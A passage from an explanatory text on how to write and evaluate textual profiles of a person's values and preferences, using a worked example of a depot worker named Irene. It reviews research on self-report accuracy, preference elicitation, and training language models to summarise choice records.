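Other denominators would better show how much remains unknown. In the original test, the profile removed 0.14 of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty, or 14 percent. No reader could remove all of the rest. If Irene gives her usual answer to each two-choice question 89 percent of the time, even someone who knew all her usual answers would still have 0.50 bits of uncertainty per question on average. That leaves 0.50 bits to learn, of which the profile supplied 28 percent and the full record 40 percent. On these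 numbers, improving the profile would help less than finding a better record or a better reader, because even a profile as good as the full record would leave 60 percent of those 0.50 bits unlearnt.

Readers often know something about the person already. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a method from research on language models that measures what one source adds to another by comparing performance with both sources to performance with the second alone. If the loss is 0.93 bits when the reader knows only Irene's age, sex and job, and 0.83 bits when the reader also has her profile, the profile adds 0.10 bits. The profile provided 0.14 bits on its own, but the reader could have guessed some of that information from her age, sex and job.

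### Four parts of an answer

Total scores don't reveal which kind of knowledge produced them. Ahn and colleagues split an answer into parts that call for different knowledge:

- The item mean is the average answer that people give to the question.
- The personal tendency is how far the person's answers lie above or below the item means overall.
- The person-by-item signal is the stable part of the answer to this particular question that the item mean and the personal tendency don't explain.
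- Noise is the part that changes when the person answers again.

Suppose Irene rates her agreement with three statements from 0 to 100, and that the tester somehow knows what she would answer on average if asked many times. Her answers then split up like this:

| Statement | Item mean | Personal tendency | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Irene's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I want praise for good work | 80 | +6 | −14 | −2 | 70 |
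| I would turn down better pay to stay near a relative | 50 | +6 | +18 | +6 | 80 |
| I would lend money to a stranger | 20 | +6 | −4 | −2 | 20 |

Irene tends to agree slightly more than other people with every statement. This may only be a habit of ticking high numbers. The questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 values corrects for such habits by comparing each score with the person's own average. Most of what makes Irene distinctive is in the person-by-item column. She cares less than most people about praise and much more about living near a relative, as her profile would suggest.

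A reader who knows nothing about Irene can still do well by predicting the item means of 80, 50 and 20. Its errors are then 10, 30 and 0, which average 13.3, so its accuracy is 100 minus 13.3, or about 87. Most of that score comes from knowing that people generally like praise and don't lend money to strangers.

Suppose another reader has her profile and predicts 60, 70 and 40. This reader correctly infers that she cares less about praise and more about her brother, but wrongly infers from her liking for small useful acts that she would lend to strangers. The errors are 10, 10 and 20, which also average 13.3, so this reader also scores about 87. The profile did not improve the accuracy score, even though the reader learned the two most distinctive things about her answers from it.

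In practice, nobody can ask Irene the same question a hundred times. Ahn and colleagues instead used a large group of people who had answered the same questions twice. They measured how far each person's answers were from the average answer to each question, then counted whatever recurred as stable and the rest as noise. They found that most of the stable part was specific to particular questions and that language models given descriptions of the people recovered little of it.

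### Correlation across questions and across people

Correlation measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the real answers. A correlation of 1 means they move together perfectly, 0 means they don't move together, and a negative value means they move in opposite directions. Researchers calculate it in two ways that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same profile.

Park and colleagues calculated the correlation across questions, separately for each person. For Irene, this means comparing the predictions of 80, 50 and 20 with her answers of 70, 80 and 20. The correlation is 0.78, even though each prediction is only the average answer to that statement. It is high because some statements get more agreement than others from nearly everyone, including Irene.

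Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people, separately for each question. Suppose Irene and two coworkers answer 80, 50 and 20 to the statement about staying near a relative. If a reader predicts the mean answer, 50, for all three, the correlation is strictly undefined because the predictions don't vary, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero. A reader who predicts 65, 50 and 35 from the three profiles puts the people in the right order and gets a correlation of 1.

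Correlation across people is the better test of a profile because a reader can score well only by telling one person from another. But everyone must have answered the same question. If half were asked whether they would move for a pay rise of £500 and the other half for one of £5,000, a reader who knew nothing about them could still predict that the second group would be more willing to move.

Predictions can correlate perfectly with people's answers and still be far off. Peng and colleagues describe two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given fuller descriptions predicts 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order, but each prediction is still wrong by one point. The second model's predictions might be good enough for choosing which of the two to help first, but they would be less useful for deciding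 whether either needs help at all. A tester should therefore report the size of the errors as well as the correlation.

Researchers who only want a population's average opinion don't need to tell individuals apart. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a set of eleven tests for simulated survey respondents, has researchers choose tests to suit the intended use. Someone who will use a profile to make decisions for Irene needs an individual-level test.

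A tester with only Irene's answers can't calculate a correlation across people, but can subtract the item means from both her answers and the predictions. Her answers become −10, +30 and 0, and the predictions from her profile become −20, +20 and +20. The correlation between the two is 0.69. The reader who predicted the item means gets three zeros and no credit. Three questions are far too few for a real test, so Ahn and colleagues pooled thousands of pairs of people and questions. They then squared the correlation to get the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

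If the noise in people's answers is random, a reader who perfectly predicts each person's usual answers can't score higher on this measure than the share of variation that is stable. If that share is 60 percent, the reader would score 0.60. Predictions based on each person's own earlier answers would score only 0.36, because those answers also contain noise.

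## Choosing what to build the profile from: statements, questionnaires, interviews or choices

The writer of a profile can learn what Irene values from her description of herself, a questionnaire, an interview or a record of her choices. These sources can conflict. Irene might write that pay hardly matters to her, although she has turned down every job that paid less than her present one. To decide which source to believe, the writer needs to know what kinds of mistakes each tends to contain.

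### How well people know their own reasons

A self-description is the easiest source to collect, since Irene needs only fifteen minutes and a sheet of paper. It can also include things that no record of her choices would contain, such as her regret about taking a job or a treatment she would refuse, but she can only write down what she knows about herself.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people know much less about the causes of their own judgements than they think. In one study, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had made any difference when asked about it directly.

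People also made the opposite mistake. Some students watched a short film while a power saw ran in the hall. They rated the film no lower than students who watched it without the noise, but 55 percent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for a reason think of what would usually cause such a judgement, as an outsider would, instead of looking inwards. Nisbett and another colleague tested this by having women read a long job application. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and then said how each fact had affected their judgements. A second group, who never saw the application, guessed what effect such facts would have.

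For judgements of the applicant's intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did about equally badly. The readers seemed to have no inside knowledge.

If the same is true of Irene, a reader would learn nothing from her explanations of her choices that they couldn't guess about anyone. Nisbett and Wilson suggest checking whether people's accounts of how they judge predict their judgements any better than their accounts of how the average person judges. This is much like giving the reader a stranger's profile to see whether the score drops.

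These experiments are weaker evidence against self-descriptions than they seem. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The job application study compared group averages, so it couldn't show whether any one reader knew something unusual about herself. Each reader also saw only one version of the application, so she couldn't notice what difference the coffee made.

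More importantly, the questions were about what had caused a judgement, not what people wanted. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, evaluations and plans. So Irene is more likely to be right when she says she would not want a week on a feeding tube than when she says she turned down a job because of her brother.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained that hardly anyone had followed up the famous article named in their title with new experiments. Their own method, called choice blindness, shows how easily people can explain a choice they never made. A researcher shows someone two photographs of faces, asks which is more attractive, and then uses a card trick to hand over the other one. Most people miss the swap and give reasons for choosing the face they had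 rejected. People might be harder to fool about a choice that mattered more to them than one between two strangers' faces. Still, being able to explain a choice fluently is poor evidence that the explanation is right.

### Stated weights and inferred weights

A researcher can ask how much each consideration matters, instead of asking for reasons, and compare the answer with the person's actual judgements. Much of the early work of this kind was on experts. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks described by 11 factors, then calculated from the ratings how each broker had used the factors. Both brokers often weighted a factor differently depending on the values of the others, which a simple list of weights would not show.

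In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared the weights experts said they used with the weights that best fitted their judgements. They concluded that all the studies had found serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson, whose own argument was supported by these discrepancies, pointed out that almost all of the studies had also found some agreement.

Market researchers use a similar method, called conjoint analysis, to work out what customers care about. They describe products that differ in several ways at once, have people rate or choose between them, and calculate the importance of each feature from the answers. Suppose Irene rates four jobs from 0 to 100:

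| Job | Distance from her brother | Pay | Weekends | Irene's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | £27,500 | Free | 85 |
| B | 10 minutes | £26,000 | Working | 55 |
| C | 1 hour | £27,500 | Working | 35 |
| D | 1 hour | £26,000 | Free | 25 |

The two nearby jobs average 70 points and the two distant ones 30, so being near her brother is worth 40 points. The same calculation gives 20 points for the extra £1,500 and 10 points for free weekends. If every pound is worth the same to her, living near her brother is worth £3,000 a year. The results also predict her ratings of jobs she hasn't seen. A nearby job with the higher pay and weekend work should get 75, 10 less than job A.

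The calculation assumes that each feature adds the same number of points whatever the other features are. Irene might care about free weekends only if she lives near enough to spend them with her brother. Four ratings are too few to test for this, though a larger study could. But more ratings would not show how much she cares about something the researcher left out, such as whether she would have to work for someone she distrusts.

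A simpler alternative, which market researchers call the self-explicated approach, is to ask for the weights directly. Suppose Irene divides 100 points between the three features and gives 55 to distance, 25 to pay and 20 to weekends. The weights calculated from her ratings are 57, 29 and 14. Both sets put all eight possible combinations of these features in the same order, so either would work equally well in her profile for choices among these jobs.

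This helps explain why simple self-reports can predict well. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, taught nine students to price imaginary diamonds from ratings of their cut, colour, clarity and carat weight. The students estimated the prices of 100 diamonds, and a computer showed them the correct price after each estimate. The correct prices came from a formula in which carat weight counted eight times as much as colour, with some random error added. Afterwards, the students ranked the four features and said how many times more important each was than the least important one.

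Most students' stated weights came close to the formula. The stated weights also predicted the students' own last 50 estimates fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.70, and a ranking of the features did about as well (0.72). Weights calculated from the estimates reached 0.80, but they were fitted to the same estimates they were predicting. Three of the nine students, however, stated weights that didn't match how they had been pricing the diamonds.

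John and Edwards concluded that the 1971 review was out of date and that people can report what matters to them. They also describe an earlier experiment by Schmitt in which stated weights did as well as calculated ones, but they explain that the test was too easy. Options that were good in one respect tended to be good in the others, so almost any weights would have given similar predictions. A fair test of Irene's stated weights therefore needs jobs that force her to give something up.

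The students had just learnt a single rule, were shown the right answer after every attempt, and had nothing at stake. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on how much family should count against money. Irene's stated weights are probably most accurate for decisions she has made many times, such as whether to swap a shift, and least accurate for decisions she has never faced.

### Answers that people make up when asked

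Both methods assume that Irene already has a view and that the researcher only has to uncover it. But many psychologists think that people construct their preferences, at least in part, when they are asked. The psychologist Amos Tversky thought that perhaps the main evidence for this was that people's answers depend systematically on how a question is asked, even when the different ways of asking ought to be equivalent.

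The best-known example is preference reversal. Suppose someone can have one of two lottery tickets. Ticket S has a 90 percent chance of winning £10, and ticket L has a 10 percent chance of winning £90, so both are worth £9 on average. The person chooses S. But when asked separately for the lowest price they would accept for each ticket, they say £8 for S and £12 for L.

These answers contradict each other, because someone who values L at £12 and S at £8 should have chosen L. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the sums on the tickets when they have to answer with a sum of money, so the £90 prize affects their prices more than their choices.

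The £3,000 figure for living near Irene's brother could have the same problem. If a researcher asked her what pay rise would make up for moving an hour away, she might think harder about money and name a different sum from the one her job ratings imply. The profile's writer should therefore collect answers in a form close to the decisions the reader will face, for example by having Irene compare job offers if the reader will be comparing them too.

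Choices are also subject to such effects. Anyone who inferred the shoppers' tastes from the stockings they picked would have been measuring the effect of where the stockings were on the table. Researchers can address this by randomizing the order, but that is hard to do with real-life choices.

If people made up their answers entirely, they would often contradict themselves when asked the same thing again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, they analysed the answers of 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in a changing order to make them harder to recognise.

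People gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on the three contested pairs. For someone at 86 percent, the test-retest ceiling is only about 76 percent, because either of the two answers compared may be the unusual one. Only five of the 52 people always gave their usual answer to all six pairs.

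People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Answers tended to be less stable among people for whom the two patients were nearly tied, judging by weights inferred from their other choices. This suggests that people have real leanings, which are enough to decide the easy cases, but work out the close ones afresh each time. A profile could record the leanings and mark the close calls as uncertain.

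Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Some relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what they believed or getting tired. A profile should reflect the first and ignore the second, but the choices alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

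At the end, the researchers asked those who had completed all five sessions how much each of the patients' eight features had influenced them. The people with the most consistent answers had relied on only a few features but tended to report that more mattered than they had used. Still, their rankings of the features matched their choices about as closely as in the other groups. A self-description can likewise include considerations that the person sincerely accepts but hardly ever acts on.

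### Questionnaires

Everyone who takes a questionnaire answers the same questions, so the results are easy to compare and no topic on the list is missed. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which measures each of 19 values with three portraits and scores each value relative to the person's own average.

Suppose Irene gives ratings of 6, 6 and 5, an average of 5.67, to the three portraits about caring for people close to her. If her average over all 57 portraits is 4.40, her score for caring is +1.27. A colleague who gives those three portraits the same ratings but has an overall average of 5.50 gets only +0.17. Subtracting the overall average corrects for a habit of ticking high numbers, but if he does care more than Irene about nearly everything, it removes a true difference between them.

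The fixed list also limits what a questionnaire can measure. None of the 19 values is honesty as such. The closest is being someone friends and family can rely on, which would be a poor substitute for Irene's habit of telling the truth even when it hurts her. No portrait is about feeding tubes, and no score shows how much pay she would give up to stay near her brother.

These gaps make it hard to predict a single decision from the scores. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) explains that a value influences a choice when something in the situation activates it, and that the values active at that moment predict the choice best. A high score for caring could therefore predict reasonably well how Irene treats people over a year, but not whether she will lend a colleague money on a bad day.

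When someone fills in the questionnaire can matter too. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults give advice on other people's dilemmas and complete versions of Schwartz's questionnaire. Some first discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who had chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards values concerned with their own interests rather than their relations with others. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no chatbot. People's broader priorities usually change only over years, so anyone collecting scores for a lasting profile should avoid doing it straight after such a conversation.

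### Interviews and questions from a language model

Interviewers can ask about things a questionnaire leaves out and get details that people wouldn't think to write down. How much they learn depends largely on the questions. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, criticise interviews that merely turn questionnaire items into questions, such as "Do you value artistic, aesthetic experiences?", because people can answer with a yes. They prefer to ask people to describe a moment when art deeply inspired them.

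Their own interview has 32 open questions. A chatbot conducted it with 357 people, taking an average of 34 minutes each. It is more focused than the two-hour life interviews Park and colleagues used. The questions draw on a theory of personality that distinguishes broad traits from personal concerns, such as goals and values, and from the story people tell about their lives, so many of them are about turning points, important relationships and hopes for the future.

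If an interviewer asked Irene whether she valued honesty, she would say yes, as nearly everyone would. If the interviewer asked about a time she decided not to tell the truth, she might talk about her aunt, and the writer would learn about an exception she would never have put in a self-description. But people may choose stories that flatter them, and something Irene did once under unusual pressure may be a bad guide to what she normally does.

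Language models have made it easy to ask each person different questions. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to find out what someone wants in up to five minutes. GPT-4 asked some of the 388 participants open questions, asked some yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for some to judge. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then used each person's conversation or paragraph to predict their answers to new questions about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept.

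Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the self-written paragraph in all three areas, although the difference for the moral questions could have been due to chance. The other kinds of question were less reliable. Overall, the model-led methods beat the paragraph in six of ten comparisons. People found answering the model's questions no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

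GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs about email addresses than with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had presumably been thinking only of familiar addresses. A model that asked about an unusual address would have exposed the problem.

In the same study, some participants spent their five minutes marking which existing articles they would want to read, while others answered the model's questions about their interests. The questions led to better predictions, especially when they were open-ended. A single statement such as "I try to avoid politics" applies to thousands of articles, while a reader with only a few marked examples has to guess what they have in common. Marking examples works better when people can recognise what they want but can't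 put it into words, or when the reader would understand their words differently.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a more systematic way for a model to choose its questions, which is to ask the one whose answer is likely to reduce uncertainty about the person most. If 97 percent of people say that family matters to them, Irene's answer to that question will provide about 0.2 bits of information on average. If people are evenly split on whether they would give up £1,500 a year to live near a brother, her answer will provide a full bit. But the second question is better only if her answer is relevant to the profile's purpose.

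A model that asks questions could also change the answers. Li and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared people who had talked to GPT-4 with people who had written a paragraph. The conversations that Rahman and colleagues studied did shift people's values, perhaps because they were discussions of dilemmas rather than interviews. The interviewer, whether a human or a model, can reduce the risk by not offering Irene any considerations until she has said what she would do.

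### Which source to use

For decisions that Irene makes often, such as swapping shifts, the best starting point is a record of what she has done. It provides plenty of examples of the same kind of decision that the reader will have to predict. The record is most useful if it includes the offers she turned down and some details of the circumstances, since a list of the shifts she worked would not show whether she had any alternative.

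A move to another depot comes up too rarely for a record of past choices to help. The writer could have Irene compare a dozen invented jobs that differ in pay, distance and hours, and ask her separately whether there is any job she would refuse at any wage. The comparisons would show how she trades pay against distance and hours, and the separate question would reveal a limit that a calculation based on those trade-offs might miss.

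For the feeding tube, there are no choices to learn from, so the writer has to rely on what Irene says. An interview about particular conditions, and about what she saw happen to her mother, would be better than asking for her general principles. Because people sometimes form a view only when asked, it would be worth asking her about the same cases again a few weeks later and recording which answers changed. A questionnaire would be the wrong tool for this decision, but it suits a researcher who needs to compare a thousand people, and it is a quick way to check that an interview hasn't missed an important part of someone's life.

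When the sources conflict, which one to follow depends on whether the reader will predict Irene's actions or choose for her. Suppose she says her health comes before money but takes every overtime shift she can get. Someone predicting whether she will work on Saturday should go by her past shifts, but an assistant that accepts shifts for her should not rely on them, because she may be trying to stop working overtime.

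## Compressing a record of choices into text

Suppose the depot's software holds a record of the 200 extra shifts it offered Irene last year, with the day, the reason for each offer and her answer. The record runs to several pages, and neither Irene nor her manager could see at a glance what it implies about her. A paragraph would be easier to read and correct, but it would leave out most of the record, so the writer needs a way to decide what to keep.

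### Asking a model for a summary

The simplest method is to give the record to a language model and ask what the person values. Sorensen and colleagues used one prompt for all their data. They showed the model some of a person's ratings and asked for a "bulleted list of values or beliefs that the rater may have". The model could speculate as long as the list was exhaustive, and the beliefs had to be general enough to apply in other situations. One profile, from a group of people who judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic, begins "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior; Focus on intent rather than impact". Seven more items follow, including a narrow definition of toxicity and general optimism.

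The researchers used three models from 2024 as writers: two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro. They trained the reader but not the writers, partly to keep the profiles readable. Four of the six datasets they used were large enough for firm conclusions. In the table, the middle columns give the reader's accuracy on held-out ratings. The last column gives the share of the usable information in a person's past ratings that Gemini's profile preserved.

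| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Gemini's profile | Past ratings | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political opinions (OpinionQA) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| Toxic chatbot conversations (DICES) | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| Moral judgements (ValuePrism) | 59.2% | none available | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

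The predictions were less accurate than the shares in the last column suggest. On the first three datasets, the profile reduced the reader's prediction loss by only 10 to 12 percent, and the past ratings reduced it by 14 to 16 percent, so most of the uncertainty about these people remained either way. Some of it must come from people's inconsistency, but the study did not estimate how much. For political opinions, a profile improved the reader's predictions about as much as eight of the person's past answers did.

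The shares may also overstate how much the profiles capture. The writer could use all the ratings set aside for it, while the reader in the comparison saw at most 32 of them, or 16 for the chatbot conversations. People in that dataset gave about 400 ratings each, so a reader that could make use of the whole record might have outperformed the profile by more.

ValuePrism needs separate treatment because each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person. Each comes with judgements about which actions it supports. The writer only had to identify the value behind a set of ratings, which is much easier than describing someone who holds many values at once. When the reader got the true statement of the value, it was right 80.1 percent of the time, better than with 32 examples. So a short text can be more informative than a long record if the writer finds the right words,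 at least when there is only one value to describe.

The smaller writers often failed to find them. On hate speech, the two Gemma models preserved 18 and 33 percent of the usable information, compared with 76 percent for Gemini. On the chatbot conversations, the reader predicted less accurately with the Gemma profiles than with no profile. The reader had learnt from only about 80 people in that dataset, so it may have relied on accidental patterns in the wording. But on political opinions, the larger Gemma model did slightly better than Gemini, perhaps because political leanings are easy to recognise in a list of answers.

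Demographic facts helped noticeably only on political opinions, where they did slightly better than the profiles. Nearly all of that benefit came from facts that are close to opinions. Political ideology alone provided more than 20 times as much usable information as race, sex, income or education. A reader with both the demographics and the profile did about as well as a reader with 32 past answers, so the profile evidently lacked information that a label like "conservative" supplied.

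The two small datasets were too noisy to support firm conclusions. One records which of several chatbot answers people preferred. Profiles "preserved" 220 percent of the usable information there, but only because the examples had given the reader almost none. The other contains the opinions of people in the United Kingdom and their written reasons. Past examples helped a model predict the wording of new reasons, but profiles did not. The examples may have helped partly by showing how a person writes, which a list of values leaves out.

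### How much the raters differed

If most people in a dataset fall into a few camps, a profile can score well by naming the right camp. To find out how many profiles each task needed, Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 profiles at random and had the reader predict people's ratings from each one. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that best fitted the whole group, assuming each person gets the profile that suits them best. They gave each new person the profile that best predicted that person's existing ratings. The table shows how much usable information these stock profiles preserved.

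| Dataset | Two profiles | Four profiles | Eight profiles | One written for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Political opinions | 51% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| Moral judgements | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

(For two profiles on political opinions, the paper has 51 percent in its main text and 56 in its full results.)

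On political opinions, one of the two groups consisted almost entirely of conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. On the chatbot conversations, one profile described tolerance of offensive language and the other sensitivity to it. People's answers to these questions seem to divide mainly along one line, and knowing which side someone is on provides at least half of what the reader can learn. Irene's profile could therefore score well on a political survey just by showing which party she leans towards, even if it didn't mention her brother.

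People didn't divide so neatly over hate speech. One person may tolerate swearing but object to stereotypes, while another feels the opposite, and two profiles can't cover all the combinations. The moral judgements came from more than 4,000 values, so no small set of profiles could have represented them. The researchers caution that low scores could also mean the search missed better groupings, since it had only 100 profiles to choose from.

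For the chatbot conversations, four stock profiles did better than a profile written specially for each person. The writer read the person's ratings and guessed at the values behind them, whereas the search tried out the stock profiles and kept the one that led to the best predictions. A profile can fit someone's record well and still be of little help to the reader.

### Rewarding a writer for correct predictions

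A writer can also learn from the reader's successes and failures. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *RLPF*, trained one by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The work dates from 2024 and used models that are now old, but later methods follow much the same steps:

1. The writer, a small Gemini model, reads a list of 50 films, books or places with the person's rating of each, and writes a summary.
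2. A larger Gemini model sees only the summary and chooses which of four items the person rated next. The other three are random.
3. The writer scores 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. It loses 0.003 for every token (a word or part of a word) above a target length.
4. The program adjusts the writer towards summaries that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from how the model originally wrote.
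5. The cycle repeats 15,000 times.

Training raised the share of correct choices from 61 to 72 percent for films, from 66 to 71 percent for books and from 48 to 56 percent for places. With the full list of 50 items, the reader chose correctly 73 percent of the time for films, 53 percent for books and 51 percent for places. For books and places, the reader did better with a summary of about 130 to 270 tokens than with the full list of 640 to 810 tokens.

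The test was fairly easy, though, because a reader can often rule out three random books by genre alone. One person in the study had rated six books by or about Europeans in colonial Kenya, including *Out of Africa* and two about the aviator Beryl Markham. The trained summary described an interest in historical fiction, mysteries and thrillers that are "well-written and engaging", but did not mention Kenya. Kenya was the most distinctive thing about the list, but mentioning it would have done little to increase the writer's reward, since the person's next book would usually be about something else.

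The trained summaries also improved the reader's answers on 16 of 19 tasks or datasets that the writer had not trained on. But when Wu and colleagues rewarded the writer for helping the reader identify people's favourite film genres, answers about genres improved by 25 percent while answers about the next film got 7 percent worse than before training. The writer had learnt to include information that helped identify genres at the expense of information that helped predict the next film.

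### Sufficiency for a set of questions

A profile can therefore be good enough only for particular questions. Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptive History Representations*, turned this into a definition. A profile is sufficient for a set of questions if, for every question in the set, it supports the same answer as the full record, with the same probability:

P(answer | profile, question) = P(answer | record, question)

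Suppose Irene's record shows that she refused 19 of 20 Sunday shifts and accepted 27 of 30 requests to cover for someone who was ill. If nothing else in the record changes those odds, a sentence giving the two rates is as useful as the full record for predicting her answers to such offers. But the full record is more useful for predicting whether she will work nights if it includes night shifts that the sentence leaves out.

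By this definition, the same sentence is also sufficient for the question about her feeding tube, because the shift record contains nothing on the subject for the writer to lose. Sufficiency tests only whether the writer preserved the relevant information in the record. The definition also requires only that some reader could recover the answers, so a profile written in code would pass. The concept of usable information covers whether a particular reader can recover them.

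Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the answers to a set of questions are enough for some further purpose, so is a profile that is sufficient for those questions. This is because the purpose depends only on the answers, which depend only on the profile. For example, if the best rota for Irene depends only on how likely she is to accept each kind of shift, a manager with a sufficient profile can draw it up without the record. A writer who knows what decisions the profile is for can therefore work backwards to the questions it must cover.

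No real profile meets this standard exactly, but a program can train a writer to come closer. The researchers split each person's history of film ratings or shopping reviews into a past and a future. The training then went as follows:

1. A program makes up questions about the future part, such as which of two films the person rated higher, so it already knows the answers.
2. The writer turns the past part into a profile.
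3. An answering model sees the profile and the questions but not the history.
4. Another model learns to tell these answers from the true ones, and the answering model earns more when its answers could pass for true.
5. A recommender, also working from the profile alone, picks an item and earns a reward based on how the person really rated it.
6. The writer earns a mixture of the last two rewards, so it does well by writing profiles that help with both.

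With films, the share of correct comparisons rose from 62 to 82 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 37 to 74 percent for the smallest model. The smallest model's gain is probably inflated, because it started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It may often have failed to give its answer in the required format and learnt to do so during training. Recommendations generally improved as the researchers added more questions per person, which fits the idea that varied questions make the writer keep more of what matters.

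### Training the writer and the reader together

In Wu's method, the reader stays the same while the writer learns to suit it. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained both. Their reader was a reward model, which gives scores to possible answers from a chat assistant so that developers can train the assistant to produce the kind people like. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score for everyone. Theirs also took a summary of the user into account, and turned the scores into a probability:

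P(the user prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the model, given a summary of Irene, scores a blunt answer 2 and a tactful one 1, the predicted probability that she prefers the blunt answer is 73 percent. With equal scores, it would be 50 percent.

Training alternates between the two models. First the writer stays fixed while the reader learns to give higher probabilities to the answers that users preferred. Then the reader stays fixed while the writer learns to produce summaries that raise those probabilities. The researchers tested the method on simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or honesty, and on others who cared about some of four such qualities. The table shows how often a reader with 3 billion parameters picked the answer the user preferred.

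| What the reader knew about the user | Two qualities | Four qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Past choices | 59.3% | 59.1% |
| A summary by GPT-4o | 59.3% | 60.8% |
| A summary by a small writer trained with the reader | 69.9% | 62.5% |
| The true description | 69.0% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o was much more capable than the small writer, but nobody had trained it to produce what this reader needed. The small writer's summary was as good as the truth with two qualities, but recovered only about a third of the possible gain with four. Training the writer alone did not work here, as accuracy with untrained readers was 42 to 54 percent, close to guessing.

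Real people were harder to predict than simulated ones. The researchers used data from 1,000 people who had each had six conversations with chatbots. After training on five of a person's conversations, the reader predicted preferences in the sixth with 62.9 percent accuracy, compared with 59.8 percent for a model that treated everyone alike. The reader did poorly on people it had not trained on. The simulated users were consistent by design and differed only in the qualities the researchers had chosen, so the results for them show how well the method works when a sentence can describe the whole person.

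### How long a profile should be

Tennenholtz and colleagues report the most specific finding on length. They varied the length limit on their film profiles, and recommendations improved as the limit rose to about 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, then levelled off or became slightly worse. This doesn't establish the right length for profiles in general, because the writer had only ten past interactions to work from. In Wu's data, ten films with their ratings take up about 160 tokens, so a 256-token profile may well have been longer than the record it summarised. The writer added interpretation, and ten ratings can support only a limited amount of it.

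*Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) compared profiles capped at 100, 300 and 400 tokens on six tasks. The 100-token profiles did worst on every task. Raising the cap from 300 to 400 tokens helped slightly on tasks that drew on the full range of a person's interests, such as matching papers to authors, where accuracy rose from 80.9 to 81.3 percent. On tasks where a few broad preferences were enough, such as predicting a rating, the 400-token profiles did about as well as the 300-token ones or slightly worse.

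Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to write summaries of LinkedIn job seekers from about 5,000 tokens of career details, searches and applications. They measured how well a predictor ranked jobs by members' interest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictor scored 0.743 with LinkedIn's standard features, 0.747 with 750 tokens of unsummarised text, and 0.769 with the best summaries. When the researchers kept only the first two lines of these already short summaries, the score fell to 0.747 because the cut removed information the predictor was using.

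*Wiki-Talkie* (2026) tested models that imitated individual Wikipedia editors in discussions, using profiles of up to 250 words. None of its four measures of similarity to the real comments improved consistently with profile length. But the study compared different people, and those with longer profiles may have been harder to imitate. A better test would compare profiles of different lengths for the same person.

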